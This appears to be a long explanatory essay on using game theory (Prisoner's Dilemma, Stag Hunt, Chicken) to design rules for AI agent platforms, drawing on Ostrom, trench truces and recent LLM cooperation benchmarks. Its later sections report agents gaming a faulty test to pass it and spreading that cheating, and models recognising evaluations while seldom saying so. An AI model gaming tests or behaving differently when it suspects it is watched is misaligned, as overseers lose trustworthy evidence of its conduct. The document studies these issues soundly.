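A recommendation works by changing what each agent expects the other to do. That can remove fear, which is the only obstacle in the Stag Hunt. It can't remove greed, because in the cap trade an agent that is certain its partner will cooperate still gains by defecting. In Chicken, the recommendation avoids this problem by assigning the agents different actions, so a robot that expects the other to go has no reason to go too.

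Choosing the wrong game can therefore lose most or all of the gain from cooperation. Suppose a platform mistakes a Stag Hunt for a Prisoner's Dilemma and inspects every interaction, at the same cost of 1.5 used earlier for the cap platform. Moving both hunters from hares to the stag raises their total from 6 to 8, but three-quarters of that gain goes on inspections that a notice could have replaced. If the platform instead mistakes the cap trade, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma, for a Stag Hunt, it publishes a notice that nobody follows, and the owners together get 2 less per trade than they would from mutual cooperation.

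In Chicken, a fine above 1 for going, enforced by inspections, would make waiting the dominant strategy and give the robots a total payoff of 6. Inspections cost 1.5, which reduces the total to 4.5. Announcing which robot waits yields 5 and needs no enforcement. The fine would be better if inspections cost less than 1.

A designer can find out which game applies by asking what an agent would do if it were certain that its partner would cooperate, and if it were certain that its partner would defect. An agent that defects in both cases is in a Prisoner's Dilemma if mutual cooperation would be better for both agents than mutual defection. The answers depend on the owners' real payoffs, which the designer has to measure or estimate.

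### Ostrom's warning about metaphors

Even a correct matrix can mislead if a designer forgets what the analyst assumed in order to write it down. In *Reflections on the commons*, Ostrom accepts that games like the herders' meadow are very useful for explaining how rational people can produce a result that none of them wants. Her objection is to using them as metaphors for policy. The argument she criticises runs roughly as follows:

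1. To solve the game, an analyst holds certain constraints fixed. The herders can't make binding agreements, for example, and they can't change the rules.
2. A policymaker finds a pasture or fishery that resembles the game and assumes that the same constraints are fixed there.
3. The people who use it therefore can't escape by themselves, so an outside authority must impose a solution.

The mistake is in step 2. The two prisoners in the original story can't change their situation, because they are in jail and the district attorney sets the terms. But many people who share a pasture or a fishery can talk, draw up rules and watch one another.

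Ostrom also points out that analysts who started from the same models reached incompatible conclusions. Some held that central government control was the only way to save a shared resource, while others held that private ownership was. The game shows that unrestrained use can ruin a resource, but not that there is only one remedy. Writers have nevertheless applied the underlying story, the "tragedy of the commons", to problems as different as famine in the Sahel, overspending by the US Congress and the organisation of the Mormon Church.

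The inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey is Ostrom's main counterexample in the chapter. About 100 fishers worked there, many in boats with crews of two or three. In the early 1970s, they were competing for the best spots, which raised their costs and sometimes led to violence. Members of the local cooperative began to experiment, and after more than a decade they had these rules:

- Each September, the fishers list everyone with a licence, including those outside the cooperative. They also list all the usable fishing sites, spaced so that nets at one don't block the fish from the next.
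- The fishers draw lots for their starting sites.
- From September to January, every boat moves one site east each day. From January to May, the boats move west. The fish migrate in the opposite direction, first west and then back east, so everyone gets an equal chance at them.

The rules need hardly any outside enforcement. A fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there early in the morning, so the person with the most reason to object will catch anyone who tries to take it. Everyone else supports the rightful user because they want the same protection when their own turns come. The fishers have settled the few breaches at the local coffeehouse.

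The competition for fishing sites resembles Chicken. Two fishers who want the same spot both lose if they fight over it, but each would rather the other gave way. The Alanya rules specify who gives way each day, and rotate so that nobody always has to. An analyst who treated the fishery like the herders' meadow would have looked for a limit on the total catch and a way to punish anyone who exceeded it, and might not have thought of a timetable.

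The Alanya case refutes the claim that only the state or private owners can solve such problems. It doesn't show how often users can solve them, and Ostrom says their ability to do so varies from case to case. The state was also involved in Alanya. National legislation had given cooperatives authority over local arrangements, and each year the fishers deposited the signed list with the mayor and local police. But officials could hardly have drawn up the list of sites themselves without fishing there for a long time.

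The cap trade has a similar hidden constraint, because each agent has to deal with the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "optional" version in which either player can walk away. Suppose Bill's and Rose's agents can each go to a dealer instead. If either does, the trade is off and both owners get 1.5. If Rose's agent defects, Bill now gets 1.5 if his agent goes to the dealer but only 1 if it defects, so defecting is no longer dominant and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Both agents going to the dealer is an equilibrium, so adding this option raises the forecast from 1 each to 1.5 each.

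The operator of a platform for AI agents has some of the district attorney's power, because its software can prevent agents from exchanging messages or signing contracts on the platform. But the operator can change these constraints, and owners may be able to get around them by using another platform or making a deal directly. Before deciding that agents need fines, a designer should therefore list the constraints in the model and check who could change each one.

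### The truces of the First World War

Northcott and Alexandrova argue more broadly that the Prisoner's Dilemma has largely failed to explain real cooperation, despite almost 16,000 articles about it since 1960. They closely examine one case, which they consider the most famous detailed application of the game and arguably the best.

During the First World War, soldiers in opposing trenches on the Western Front often avoided harming each other. They held their fire at mealtimes, for instance, or treated certain areas as safe, although their commanders tried hard to stop them. In 1984 the political scientist Robert Axelrod explained this "live and let live" system with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using evidence from Ashworth's history of trench warfare. The argument has four steps:

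1. The players were small units, such as battalions, that faced each other across no man's land. Each could shoot to kill or deliberately do no damage.
2. In the short run, a unit did better by damaging the enemy, whether or not the enemy was doing the same, because a weaker enemy would be less dangerous if headquarters ordered a battle.
3. Both units preferred mutual restraint to mutual damage. Together with step 2, this makes a single encounter a Prisoner's Dilemma.
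4. The same units faced each other for long periods, so they could sustain restraint by retaliating against anyone who broke it.

Axelrod compared the soldiers' behavior to Tit for Tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies whatever the other player did last. Tit for Tat had won the computer tournaments he organized for the repeated game.

Much of the history fits the Prisoner's Dilemma. Units retaliated against breaches of a truce, but in a limited way. They also showed that they could do more harm, for example by shooting accurately at an empty barn. When one battalion replaced another, the departing soldiers explained the local understandings to the newcomers, so a truce could outlast the soldiers who had started it.

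The truces collapsed after senior commanders began ordering frequent raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers could pretend to shoot at the enemy, but they couldn't fake a raid, because headquarters expected prisoners or casualties as proof. Each raid provoked another. In game-theoretic terms, headquarters had introduced a rule it could monitor, and the rule removed the soldiers' option of cooperating with the enemy.

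#### Was it a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Some critics reject step 2. Gelman (2008), in *Methodology as ideology*, argues that soldiers held their fire because doing so immediately reduced their own risk. Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005) quotes his central point that firing a weapon "exposes yourself as a possible target". If so, holding fire was the best choice even in a single encounter, and no threat of retaliation is needed to explain it. In a post for Good Authority, Gelman adds that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get soldiers to shoot, and credits Joanne Gowa with making the same criticism in 1986.

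A reader defended Axelrod in the comments on *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years* (2010) by pointing out that the soldiers faced each other for months. But repeated encounters are needed to explain the soldiers' restraint only if they would otherwise have gained by shooting, and Gelman denies that they would have.

The disagreement comes partly from whether the player is a soldier, a battalion or headquarters, since each faces a different game. A soldier who fires today may draw fire today. A battalion that expects an attack next month may gain from having fewer enemies opposite. Allied headquarters was fighting a war of attrition, so it benefited from equal losses on both sides. Neither side in the dispute measured these payoffs.

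The two accounts make different predictions about units that expected to move on the next day. If soldiers held their fire only to avoid immediate danger, truces should have been as common between these units as between others. If they were protecting a longer relationship, truces between these units should have been rarer. The briefings for newcomers don't show which account is right, since a battalion could have passed on the advice for either reason.

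#### What the game didn't explain

Northcott and Alexandrova accept that many details are consistent with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but they consider consistency far too weak a test, because the same details are consistent with the law of gravity. They also raise several more specific objections.

Some of the model's predictions were wrong. Two players using Tit for Tat never break a truce, but breaches were common. Retaliation was typically three times as strong as the original breach, whereas Tit for Tat would have matched it. The soldiers needed ways to stop each breach from setting off an endless exchange, and the model doesn't include any.

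The model also leaves out things that kept the truces going. Soldiers came to see keeping a truce as a moral matter and turned harmless firing into a ritual. Axelrod recognised both developments and suggested treating the moral change as a change in the payoffs, but then the soldiers might no longer have been playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. A two-player model also leaves out the artillery, which the enemy could not easily reach. When enemy guns shelled them, infantry persuaded their own gunners to shell the enemy's infantry, who then pressed the enemy's gunners to stop.

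Most importantly, the game doesn't explain why truces formed in some places and not in others. Ashworth estimated that they existed about a quarter of the time. Much of the front had the same kind of repeated contact, so that contact alone can't explain the difference. Ashworth attributed it largely to the different attitudes and incentives of elite and ordinary units. Truces formed overwhelmingly between ordinary units.

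Northcott and Alexandrova conclude that the history already provided a better explanation. They doubt that the game was useful even as a source of ideas, because the soldiers understood reciprocity. One soldier's short story shows an understanding, without game theory, of how raids threatened a truce and what it would take to save one. In the story, the British are under orders to raid, so they visit the German trench and ask for a volunteer prisoner, offering money and a stray dog in return. The Germans refuse but hand over the body of a soldier who has just died, on condition that he gets a decent burial, and headquarters is satisfied.

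In the memoir *A Passion for Cooperation*, Axelrod recalls that he chose the trench truces as an illustration and did not expect them to convince anyone, since they were one case picked from a huge number of historical events. Many readers found them compelling anyway. Axelrod's view of what the case can prove is reasonable, but the original study was more ambitious. It set out to explain how the truces started and lasted, why they broke down, and why they were rare in other wars.

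Axelrod also accepts that Tit for Tat does badly when players can misunderstand each other, because one mistake can set off a long series of retaliations. When Axelrod and Jianzhong Wu reran the tournament's 63 strategies with occasional errors, a more generous version of Tit for Tat that let 10% of defections go unpunished did well. But this change makes the soldiers' behavior in the trenches harder to explain. They faced frequent breaches, so under the revised theory they should have retaliated less than Tit for Tat would, when they actually retaliated about three times as much.

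#### Defences of the game

The trench study is only one case, so it can't establish that the Prisoner's Dilemma rarely explains anything. Northcott and Alexandrova reply that the study became famous because so few other detailed applications exist. They cite reviews of biology that found almost no confirmed examples in nature, with a study of an RNA virus as the one exception. In *How Models Fail*, Arnold (2015) also finds almost no successful empirical applications in three decades of simulating the repeated game.

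They then consider whether the thousands of laboratory experiments on the game justify the effort. These experiments mostly show that cooperation depends on things outside the payoff matrix, such as how the experimenter labels the choices or whether the players are friends. This suggests that the game needs additions even under controlled conditions.

Economists sometimes defend the game by defining preferences as choices. On this view, the payoffs only summarise what people choose, so it doesn't matter what soldiers felt or thought. Northcott and Alexandrova object that this would discard most of Ashworth's explanation, which depends on fear and trust. It wouldn't fix the game's predictions either, because people's choices also depend on factors the matrix leaves out.

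Another defence is that the game can show what people ought to do, even if it doesn't predict what they will do. This is closest to how rule designers use the game. Northcott and Alexandrova reply that the advice is good only if people really are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which is the same problem as before. For the robots at the doorway, advice that suits one game can cause a collision in another.

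A platform's designer does have one advantage over Axelrod, who had to infer the payoffs of soldiers who had fought decades earlier. The designer sets some of the payoffs directly. If the platform's software moves 2 from an agent that keeps its cap to the agent that handed one over, that part of the matrix is correct by construction. But the designer doesn't set how much a cap is worth to its owner or what other options the owner has. Northcott and Alexandrova themselves mention claims that similar models helped in designing radio spectrum auctions, though as a source of ideas for the designers.

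Veit, in *Modeling Morality*, defends simple models against this criticism by arguing that researchers should judge them in groups. One example is a set of twenty models by J. McKenzie Alexander, which combine four aspects of morality, such as trust and fairness, with five ways of deciding who meets whom. No single model tells us much about real societies, but together they support the conclusion that the structure of a population affects whether moral behavior can spread. Veit connects the models to the world with a form of inference from the economist Robert Sugden. Applied to the trenches, it would go like this:

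1. In the model, repeated contact causes restraint.
2. Repeated contact occurred in the trenches.
3. Restraint occurred in the trenches.
4. So there is reason to believe that repeated contact caused the restraint there.

The conclusion is modest, and it becomes weaker if another factor that was present, such as the danger of drawing fire, would have had the same effect. Testing the model under many assumptions makes step 1 more secure, but it can't rule out the other cause.

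Veit's better evidence is a case in which a model guided research. One hypothesis was that people first cooperated in order to hunt big game, a real-life Stag Hunt. Researchers could see from the matrix which payoffs to check, and evidence then suggested that hunting big game brought people less than gathering food did, so the hypothesis was probably wrong. Rosenberg and Linquist proposed shared child care as an alternative with the same structure.

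Volkov argues in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* that models of this kind can explain something once researchers specify exactly what they are trying to explain. Being specific also helps with the trenches, where repeated contact plausibly helps explain why existing truces lasted but does little to explain why three-quarters of the front had none. Similarly, a model of why agents on a platform keep to an agreement may not explain why so few of them make one.

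### Two environments with the same matrix

An accurate matrix can also leave out what a designer needs to know. Leibo and colleagues showed this in 2017 with agents that learned by trial and error in two simple video games. Those agents were far more limited than current ones, but the result is as much about the games as about the agents.

In Gathering, two players collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a while. A player can also fire a beam. If it hits the other player twice, that player disappears for a set time, and the one who fired can collect apples alone. Hitting the other player earns no points by itself. Cooperating means leaving the other player in peace, and defecting means attacking often.

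In Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey. When one catches it, every wolf close enough gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are close enough. Cooperating means hunting together, and defecting means hunting alone.

In both games, cooperating takes a whole series of moves, so the researchers had to construct the two options before they could write down a matrix. For Gathering, they proceeded as follows:

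1. They trained agents under different conditions. Agents became aggressive when apples were scarce and a hit removed a player for a long time, and were more peaceful when apples were plentiful.
2. They labelled the peaceful agents cooperators and the aggressive ones defectors.
3. They matched the two kinds of agent against each other to build an empirical game with four cells.

When the matrix for Gathering was a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent gained by removing a peaceful rival. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never did. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken, depending on the conditions. An analyst who saw only a Prisoner's Dilemma matrix from each environment would have treated the two environments as the same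 problem.

The researchers then gave the agents larger neural networks, which let them learn more complicated behavior. Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.

The results differ because different behaviors are hard to learn in the two games. In the apple game, an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring the other player, but hitting a moving rival with a beam takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simple, while hunting together requires coordination. A larger network made the harder behavior easier to learn, which was attacking in the apple game and cooperating in Wolfpack. Changing the four payoffs could not represent this effect, because they describe what each behavior earns once an agent has learned it.

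Reducing a game to a matrix can also mislead an analyst about the effect of patience. In the repeated cap trade, agents that care more about the future find it easier to sustain cooperation, because they have more to lose from retaliation. In both video games, though, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily. In Gathering, this was probably because an attack benefits the attacker only later, when it has the apples to itself. The matrix combines the immediate loss from attacking and the later gain into a single number, so it doesn't show this effect.

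Leibo and colleagues list other things a matrix leaves out. Agents often see only part of their surroundings, and they can react to what another agent is starting to do. Cooperation is also a matter of degree, so the researchers had to choose a level of aggression above which an agent counted as a defector.

These differences affect which rule a designer should try. A signal that tells both wolves where to meet would make the difficult part of cooperating easier. In Gathering, agents can cooperate without coordinating, and a signal that reveals the other player's location could make attacks easier. A designer might do better there to limit how often a player can fire or to make the apples grow back faster.

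## Whether behaviour in test games carries over to deployment

The agents that collected apples and hunted in packs learned everything they did inside those games. A language-model agent already has habits from its training, and it may act differently on a booking site than in a researcher's game. So even if a designer has chosen the right game, they need a reason to expect agents to play it on the platform as they did in the test.

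Cecilia Tilli, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, argues that running more Prisoner's Dilemmas on language models won't provide that reason. Northcott and Alexandrova doubted that the game describes real situations, whereas Tilli mainly doubts that the models' behaviour would stay the same outside it. Tilli accepts that such games illustrate how cooperation fails and that their results are easy to classify, but gives five reasons not to rely on them as forecasts:

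1. The scenarios are too simple to generalise from. More complex ones create a new problem, because it becomes hard to tell whether an agent is cooperative or just good at reasoning.
2. Changes in wording that leave the game untouched can change what agents do.
3. The classic games appear in the training data, which may influence how a model plays them.
4. The agents are not very strategic. An agent may cooperate only because it hasn't noticed that defecting pays, which gives false reassurance.
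5. A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently.

Tilli relied on studies from 2023 to 2025, and newer evidence supports some of these points better than others.

### Realistic stories for simple games

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, kept the simple games but made the situations more realistic. They built and ran the test as follows:

1. They took 1,612 entries from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI. GPT-5.1 judged that 604 of them involved several parties whose choices affect one another, and matched each of these to the two-player games that might describe it.
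2. For each match, GPT-5.1 wrote a story from each player's side. The story described in words how good each outcome would be for that player, without giving numbers.
3. GPT-5.1 also scored the stories for realism and for how well they fitted the game. The researchers kept 1,535 of 1,816.
4. Fifteen models read both sides of each story and recommended an action for each player, so each model in effect played against itself.

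In one story, two psychiatrists run the same drug trial at different hospitals. Each can explain every risk to patients or rush them into signing. Each gains by rushing while the other is careful, but both do worse if both rush than if both are careful, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of all scenarios and 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 2,009 scenarios, the figures were 62% and 44%.

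| Game | Scenarios | Best total reached |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 490 | 47% |
| **Chicken** | 379 | 77% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 317 | 57% |
| **Coordination** (players only need to match) | 180 | 80% |
| **Battle of the Sexes** (players want to match but prefer different options) | 141 | 47% |
| **No Conflict** (the same choice is best for both) | 28 | 100% |

These averages combine very different results from individual models. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 reached mutual cooperation 98% of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time. Self-play also overstates how often a cooperative model would reach mutual cooperation with other models. When the researchers combined the recorded answers of different models, Opus's rate of mutual cooperation fell by 44 percentage points because many of its partners defected.

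The stories only partly address the objection that the games are too simple, because the players still move once, with no history and nobody else to deal with. Realism also made the choice of game less certain, since each of the 604 risks fitted three games on average. Cobben and colleagues reply that a model's failure in such a clean setting is informative. That is a good reason to treat failures as warnings, but success there is much weaker evidence that a model will cooperate on a busy platform.

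### What the wording changes

The researchers also gave 14 of the models the same games as bare payoff matrices, with the actions labelled A and B. The table shows how often six of the models reached mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemmas:

| | Story | Bare matrix |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 98% | 0% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 84% | 8% |
| **GPT-4o** | 79% | 29% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 0% |
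| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 0% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 0% |

Across all 14 models, the average fell from 50% to about 3%. Adding the numbers to the stories had a smaller effect than replacing the stories with numbers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, adding them lowered the share of best outcomes by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The GPT-5 models were among those that changed most, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed.

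With no added rule, the newer models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments also defected almost every time, but they had instructions to maximise their own points. The results from the bare matrices suggest that removing the story is enough to produce near-total defection.

The payoffs have the same order in both versions, so the difference must come from something else in the story. The drug trial involves patients, and a model that won't rush them may be protecting them rather than cooperating with the other psychiatrist. If so, it would refuse whatever the other psychiatrist did, and it isn't really playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, because it ranks the outcomes differently from the matrix. Its refusal also wouldn't predict how it would trade caps, where no outsider has anything at stake, or set prices, where cooperating with the other seller harms customers.

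An agent's assigned role can similarly compete with payoffs to influence its choices. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of these, the payoffs gave an equilibrium in which the industrialist polluted, the government didn't regulate, the activist didn't campaign and the citizen bought the cheap product. The researchers varied whether agents received a description of their role's motives and whether they saw the payoffs.

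With role descriptions, the agents almost never reached this equilibrium, even when they had the full table of payoffs. When agents had the payoffs but no role descriptions, Qwen2.5-32B reached it in 90% of runs and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B in 65%. The Llama and Mistral models never did. All four are small, older models, and the measure is strict, because a run misses the equilibrium if even one activist campaigns.

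Here the role description changed the effect of the payoffs. Showing Qwen2.5-32B the payoffs made a difference of about 90 points without a role description and almost none with one. A designer comparing rules therefore can't assume that such effects shift every result by the same amount and can be ignored. Since a fine works by changing payoffs, it could look effective in a test without role descriptions and then fail with agents that have them.

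Cobben and colleagues also tested rules, by adding a sentence or two to each story. A mediator helped most, raising the share of best outcomes by 31 points across six models. However, the added text recommended the action that led to a good joint outcome, so the models may just have followed advice. By contrast, the mediators in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues made moves for the agents that delegated to them.

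In Chicken, two of the added rules made outcomes worse. Each player read that the other had promised, or signed a contract, to give way. Models often responded by going straight ahead, and crashes rose from 6% of games to 26% with promises and 38% with contracts. Two robots at a doorway fail in the same way when each expects the other to wait. In this case, a simple game correctly predicted what models did in a realistic story.

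### Games the models already know

One experiment told its agents, "You are participating in a public goods game". *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) points out that a model is likely to recognise this from its training data. Changing the name may not prevent this. In another experiment, based on a well-known problem about a crowded bar called El Farol, the researchers shortened the name to "Bar" and the agents behaved the same way, possibly because they still recognised the structure of the problem.

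Presenting a game as a story also does little to hide it from current models. When Cobben and colleagues asked models to identify the type of game, Gemini 3 Flash was right 97% of the time, GPT-5.2 96% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 91%, while the small Llama 3.2 3B was right only 11% of the time. This objection has therefore become stronger as models have improved.

Recognising a game doesn't determine how a model plays it. GPT-5.2 can nearly always identify the game, but it reached mutual cooperation in 59% of the stories and none of the bare matrices. It may also identify games only when asked. Changing the game so that the familiar answer is wrong is a better way to test whether a model is repeating that answer.

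### Whether agents respond to incentives

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game about preventing a disaster. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability *p*.

1. If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 and keeps 20 for certain.
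2. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, which is 40(1 − *p*) on average.
3. Paying is better for the group if 20 > 40(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/2.

Contributing a fair share, the familiar answer, is clearly wrong at *p* = 0, because there is no disaster to prevent and every unit contributed is lost.

The researchers tested five models that a company might plausibly use to run many agents, with six copies of the same model in each group. The original prompt didn't state the player's goal. Another version told each player that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows the average total that each player paid:

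| | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| **Best for the group** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

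Under the original prompt, four of the five models paid even when there was no risk. Stating the goal in the prompt mostly stopped this, except with Grok, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then paid little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. No attitude to risk can justify paying when there is no risk, although a player who strongly dislikes risk might reasonably pay when the risk is 10%.

The models' answers to direct questions were often better than their play. In separate calls, the researchers asked whether paying a fair share or paying nothing had the higher average payoff. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but in the game they paid almost the same amount at low and high risk. A platform therefore shouldn't treat a model's answer about how it would respond to a fine as a forecast.

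Tilli's warning about false reassurance applies to these results. Grok's groups reached the target in every game, so a test that counted only successes would have given them a perfect score. But they kept contributing after the pool was full, and each player's expected payoff averaged only 5 units.

Language models can sometimes act strategically. Most newer models find the dominant strategy in a bare payoff matrix, and contracts greatly increased cooperation in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues. Huynh and colleagues also didn't test the strongest models available, and the versions of Qwen and Grok they used don't reason step by step. The remaining objection is that a model able to work out the best choice may still not make it, depending on the prompt and the task.

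### Tests that models recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. To check for it, Cobben and colleagues had another model read 2,666 samples of the tested models' reasoning, or summaries of it. Only 9 (0.34%) showed a model recognising the test and changing its behaviour to pass.

However, a model's written reasoning may not show most of the cases in which it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them less often (72%) but said so more often (11%).

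A good result is hard to interpret if the model suspected a test, even though the suspicion may not have changed its behaviour. Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of games and cooperates in 72% of all games. It might cooperate 72% of the time whether or not it suspects a test, or it might cooperate in 90% of the games where it suspects one and never in the others (0.8 × 90% = 72%). The overall rate can't distinguish these cases, but in the second the model would cooperate much less on a platform where it believed its choices were real.

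Test games could also understate how cooperative a model is in deployment. A model that thinks a payoff matrix is a textbook exercise may defect because that is the textbook answer, but cooperate when it deals with real people's agents. Correcting for evaluation awareness therefore requires knowing how often a model suspects a test and how its behaviour changes when it does.

### Group size and copying

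Two-player games would miss some effects of large groups even if an agent behaved identically in tests and on a platform. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for three games and then turn them into code. Half the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group and half for a selfish one. Because running code takes little compute, the researchers could simulate 512 users who, over 2,000 generations, copied the model and attitude of more successful users.

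In the table, 0% is the lowest total payoff that the game allows and 100% is the highest.

| | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 65% | 4% | 60% | 89% |
| **Preventing a disaster** | 57% | 23% | 82% | 91% |
| **Shared resource** | 91% | 15% | 44% | 81% |

The researchers suggest that cooperation survives better in small groups because some of these groups, by chance, consist entirely of cooperative agents. These groups do so well that other users copy them. A group of 64 is almost never entirely cooperative by chance.

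Group size also changes the incentive to contribute. The public goods game doubles each contribution and splits it equally among the group. A player who contributes 1 therefore gets back 2/64, or about 0.03, in a group of 64, 0.5 in a group of four, and 1 in a group of two. In a group of two, a player loses nothing by contributing, so there is no dilemma to test.

Large groups caused problems even without copying. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies did well with any mix of attitudes when they shared a resource in groups of four, but groups of 64 reached only half of the possible welfare, even when every strategy was meant to serve the group. Willis and colleagues present their results as signs of risk rather than precise forecasts, since the model leaves out real users' habits and switching costs.

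A population can grow while its groups stay the same size, and larger populations can have the opposite effect to larger groups. Huynh and colleagues also simulated owners copying successful models, with groups fixed at six agents. When the whole population was a single group, copying favoured Qwen, which paid the least, because the lowest payer in a group always earns the most. At 90% risk, groups reached the target in 47% of games with copying, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 with randomly formed groups, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Platform operators therefore need to know both how many agents meet at once and how widely owners look when they choose whom to copy.

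Agents can also copy each other directly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to pass it.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this increase to the wording of the team's instructions rather than to teamwork. They included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and when single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

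The agents later influenced one another. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and marking the cheat as rejected did little to reduce this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A rare behaviour matters much more when other agents can copy it. If each agent independently cheats with probability 7%, the chance that at least one cheats is 14% in a pair, 25% in a team of four and 69% in a team of 16. If the team has a shared record, every agent on it can then see the cheating.

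The programming agents copied their teammates' cheating even though it had not harmed them, so this was not retaliation of the kind seen in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. This complicates reputation rules, because other agents can learn how to cheat from a record that exposes cheats.

### Measuring the properties of agents

Tilli proposes studying the properties that make agents cooperate or fail to, instead of judging agents by how they play whole scenarios. Tilli's list, which came out of a workshop in 2025, has five groups:

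- Motives, such as whether an agent will give something up to help others, or dislikes seeing them do better.
- Understanding of itself and others, such as whether it can predict their responses and judge whom to trust.
- Communication and commitment, such as whether it keeps promises at a cost, deceives or makes threats.
- Norms, such as whether it notices a group's norms, follows them and punishes those who don't.
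- Strategy, such as whether it pursues goals consistently, looks for Pareto improvements and resists exploitation.

This requires one kind of research to measure how strongly a particular agent has a property, and another to find out how that property affects the results of interaction. In GovSim, for example, agents managed shared resources more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

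Researchers can test a single property with many tasks, so the result depends less on the wording of any one task. Some of those tasks can also look less like tests. Tilli distinguishes between what an agent can do and what it tends to do, and Huynh and colleagues found this difference between the answers their models gave and how the models played.

Tilli acknowledges that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another. For example, the programming agents' 7% rate of cheating when alone gave little idea of what they would do after seeing a teammate cheat. A useful set of measurements would therefore have to include how easily other agents influence the one being tested. Current agents' tendencies also largely reflect training to be helpful and harmless. Developers may train other agents for different purposes, so these tendencies may be a poor guide to how later agents will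 behave.

Another difficulty is that experimenters usually tell agents what to care about. Many prompts instruct an agent to maximise its points, and Anagnou and Salge argue that the results then follow largely from the payoffs the experimenter chose. On a real platform, a purchasing agent might be told to "get a good deal" while its training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent, and neither goal is scored. A test with explicit points can't show which goal the agent will put first.

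Anagnou and Salge suggest giving a model the same situation twice, once with explicit payoffs and once with ordinary instructions that don't specify what matters. The difference in its behaviour shows which concerns come from its training. They also suggest using logs to reconstruct a deployed system at a particular moment, then rerunning it with one change, such as removing the agents' ability to punish one another. A platform that did this would test agents with their real instructions and partners, although a model might still detect that it was in a replay.

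Tilli's proposal keeps simulated games as a way to check predictions. The analyst measures the agents' properties, uses them to predict how a group will do, and then runs the game to see whether the prediction was right.

The disaster game shows why the last step is needed. When the pool was one round of fair shares short before the final round, Qwen contributed nothing in 92% of cases, while Gemini almost always contributed. An analyst who knew only this might predict that groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent would reach the target in about 8% of games, or two or three out of 30. They reached it in 11. Groups made up only of Gemini agents never missed the target, so the analyst would be right that one Qwen agent does serious damage, but would overestimate how often. The 92% applies only when the pool is exactly one round short, so the analyst would next check how often the mixed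 groups were in that position.

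## From a model's result to a policy

Suppose a rule has done well in a model, and the analyst has checked the agents' behaviour as carefully as in the disaster game. A policymaker still has to decide whether to adopt the rule in a real market. The result supports adopting it only if five other things are true:

1. The game captures the incentives that the agents and their owners actually face.
2. The agents respond to the rule as the analyst forecast.
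3. If the game has several equilibria, the agents reach a good one.
4. Someone can enforce the rule as well as the model assumes.
5. The analyst has counted everyone the rule affects.

If each of the five premises independently has an 80% chance of being true, there is only a 33% chance that all five are true. The rule might still work if one of them is false, but the model would no longer be a good reason to expect it to.

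### Public logs with sanctions

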